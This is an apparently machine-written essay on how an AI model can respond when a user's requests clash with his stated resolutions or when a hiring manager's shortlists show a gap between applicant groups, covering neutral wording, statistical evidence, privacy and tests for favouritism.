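There is little evidence about how models handle a broken resolution. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Model Spec as possible, and reported that newer models complied better than older ones. It attributed a small part of the improvement to judging older models by more recent rules. These results predate the October 2026 revision, so they don't measure how well models follow that revision's new guidance. Ellis and Huang found that Claude sided with written instructions over past choices more often than GPT-5.4 did, but their participants had made no resolutions.

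### What could the assistant say?

On Monday at 11 p.m., the user types, "Order the usual ice cream." The assistant replies, "On Sunday you asked me to help you stop ordering sweets late at night. Do you want to make an exception tonight?" If he says yes, the assistant places the order without further comment; if he says no, it doesn't order.

The reply mentions one fact he already knows and asks one question he can answer in a word. It doesn't predict that he will sleep badly or tell him what he really wants. "It looks as though you don't care about your health" would be a diagnosis that the orders don't support, since people often break health resolutions they still hold. "Are you sure? Remember how you felt this morning" stays closer to the facts but pushes him towards one answer.

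Kanwal and Tran argue that no way of asking, however careful, is completely neutral. They cite the finding that people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the figures are equivalent. Similarly, "Shall I help you break your promise?" and "Shall I get your usual?" offer the same choice but favour different answers. The assistant can reduce the influence of its wording by mentioning both the resolution and the possibility of an exception.

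Suppose the manager's AI assistant can see the applicants' files and equal-opportunities forms. She asks it to draft this week's interview invitations. It does so and adds, "You have shortlisted 300 of the last 1,000 applicants from group A and 220 of the last 1,000 from group B, and the two groups had similar records. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but I can't tell from the figures what caused it. Would you like to reread this week's files without the names before I send the invitations?"

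She might reply, "That can't be right. The records must have been different." The assistant could answer, "They may have been. I can ask a colleague to compare a sample from each group without names. Should I hold the invitations until then?" She can then decide whether to wait. The assistant has given her the figures and a way to check them without accusing her of anything. If it used words such as "prejudice" or "unconscious bias", it would be claiming to know the cause, when she might be favouring people who share her hobbies.

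The assistant also needs enough evidence before it raises the matter. At her usual rates, the gap would typically reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance only after about 230 applications from each group. If the assistant spoke up after the first fifty, it would often be reporting noise. Even with enough data, checking each manager once at that threshold would wrongly flag about 5% of fair managers, and checking every week would wrongly flag more. This is another reason to present the tally as something to look into.

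### Why the applicants' claim does not depend on the manager

Three managers could have the same tally even if one sincerely believes in equal treatment, another praises it only to please the personnel department, and the third is somewhere in between. What each manager values may affect how much we blame her and how the assistant should approach her, but the applicants from group B have lost the same number of places in each case.

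The manager couldn't make the gap fair by endorsing it either, because she can't accept its consequences on the applicants' behalf. Reflective endorsement can settle a question about someone's own life, such as whether ice cream is worth the lost sleep, because most of the consequences are theirs to accept.

Anthropic makes a related distinction between the people whose instructions Claude should follow and the people whose interests it should consider. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. Likewise, an assistant that screens applications for the manager doesn't have to argue for any applicant, but it should not help her treat applicants unfairly.

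The Model Spec has a similar example, which Clubic describes, in which a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, but the model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it has failed and ask whether the user will pay. Even if he still badly wants the fee cancelled after thinking it over, that doesn't entitle him to have the airline deceived.

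A manager has a lot of discretion over hiring. Anthropic wants Claude to follow a business's instructions without demanding reasons if a legitimate one is plausible, and to be more cautious the more harm an instruction could do. She can prefer experience to qualifications, or ask for candidates who can work on Saturdays, without justifying it to her assistant. But if she tells it to rank new applicants by the pattern in her past shortlists, it should decline to copy the gap between the groups. It could say, "I can rank them by the criteria in the job advertisement. I don't want to use the earlier shortlists, because the gap between the groups would carry over."

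The café owner's applicants have the same claim. The assistant should rank them by skill, and if he asks it to leave out foreigners, it should refuse that part of the request. It doesn't need to ask first whether he wants to be prejudiced. In many countries, it is also illegal to reject applicants because of their ethnic group or nationality.

People disagree about whether it is fair for an employer to favour an under-represented group when two candidates are equally good. An assistant shouldn't decide that for a company, but it can apply a lawful policy that the company has openly adopted. The manager's gap is a much easier case, because nobody adopted it as a policy and she would reject it.

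### Old resolutions, repeated questions and private chats

People can easily avow values without being committed to them. The manager can praise equality without meaning it, and people often forget their resolutions within days. But an insincere avowal does little harm under the approach described here. The fair ranking of applicants is the same whether or not the manager is sincere, and if the user never meant his resolution, the assistant has only asked him an unnecessary question.

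Old avowals are more of a problem. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people's preferences change with age, circumstances and mood, and that choosing something can make people like it more, especially if their original preference was weak. A resolution the user made in January may not describe what he wants in June, even if he has never withdrawn it. The assistant could agree an end date with him at the start. It could also ask him once a month whether he wants to keep, relax or drop the resolution, and do so at noon, when he is less likely to be thinking about dessert.

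Repeated questions can become nagging. Suppose placing an order that the user would have dropped if asked is ten times as bad for him as the annoyance of one question. Asking is then worthwhile if it changes his mind more than one time in ten.

At first the assistant doesn't know how often that will be. If it treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, its estimate after *n* confirmations in a row is 1 / (*n* + 2), which is 1 in 10 after eight and 1 in 11 after nine. On these invented figures, after nine confirmations in a row it should stop asking at night and raise the matter once at noon instead. If he then says he still wants the nightly question, the assistant should go back to asking it.

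Privacy is a more serious objection, because an assistant that looks for conflicts between words and behaviour has to watch both. In one Model Spec example that Mowshowitz describes, a user asks the model to order pad thai, and the model can see an old email in which the user told another restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. The model should mention the email and ask whether to add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or tell the new restaurant without asking. Mowshowitz agrees with the general point but finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts.

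The assistant can likewise mention the user's resolution to him, because he shared it to get the assistant's help. The assistant should not mention it to the shop, or to a friend who asks what the user would like for his birthday.

Counting the manager's shortlists by group is part of checking the work she asked the assistant to help with, but searching her private chats for signs of prejudice is not. A complaint one evening about a colleague from group B would be very weak evidence about how she reads applications. Even an IAT score is imprecise for one person. The search could also do harm if the assistant was wrong, or if her employer could read its conclusions. A company that wants to audit its shortlists can do so openly, using the decisions themselves.

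### Is the assistant just taking the side it approves of?

The assistant follows the manager's words but the café owner's behaviour. This may look like a preference for whichever is more respectable. Experiments on the "true self" found that people tend to see the values they themselves approve of as a person's real values, and a model trained on human writing and ratings could easily pick up the same habit.

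In the two hiring cases, a better reason is that the applicants have the same claim against both employers, and the assistant should give that reason if either employer asks. Telling the café owner that he is fair-minded deep down would be flattery based on a guess, and he could reasonably resent it.

When no one else is affected, a good check is to consider a case with the values reversed. Suppose a woman who works too much has resolved to have dinner with friends every Friday, but each week she tells the assistant to cancel and book her a gym class. The assistant should ask her the same short question that it asks the man about his ice cream. If it questions only him, it is using his resolution as an excuse to promote health.

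This symmetry has limits. If someone resolved to eat nothing for ten days, the assistant would have good reason to question the resolution, and no reason to remind him of it if he asked for soup. In responding this way, the assistant would be acting to prevent serious harm, and it should say so.

Developers could test for this kind of favouritism with pairs of conversations that differ only in whether most people would approve of the user's resolution or of the request that breaks it. One user might give up sweets and then ask for cake, while another gives up dieting and then asks for a calorie count. Developers could record how often the model obeys, asks for confirmation, refuses or lectures in each case. If it asks the first user for confirmation much more often than the second, it is responding more to the content of the resolution than to the fact that the user made one.
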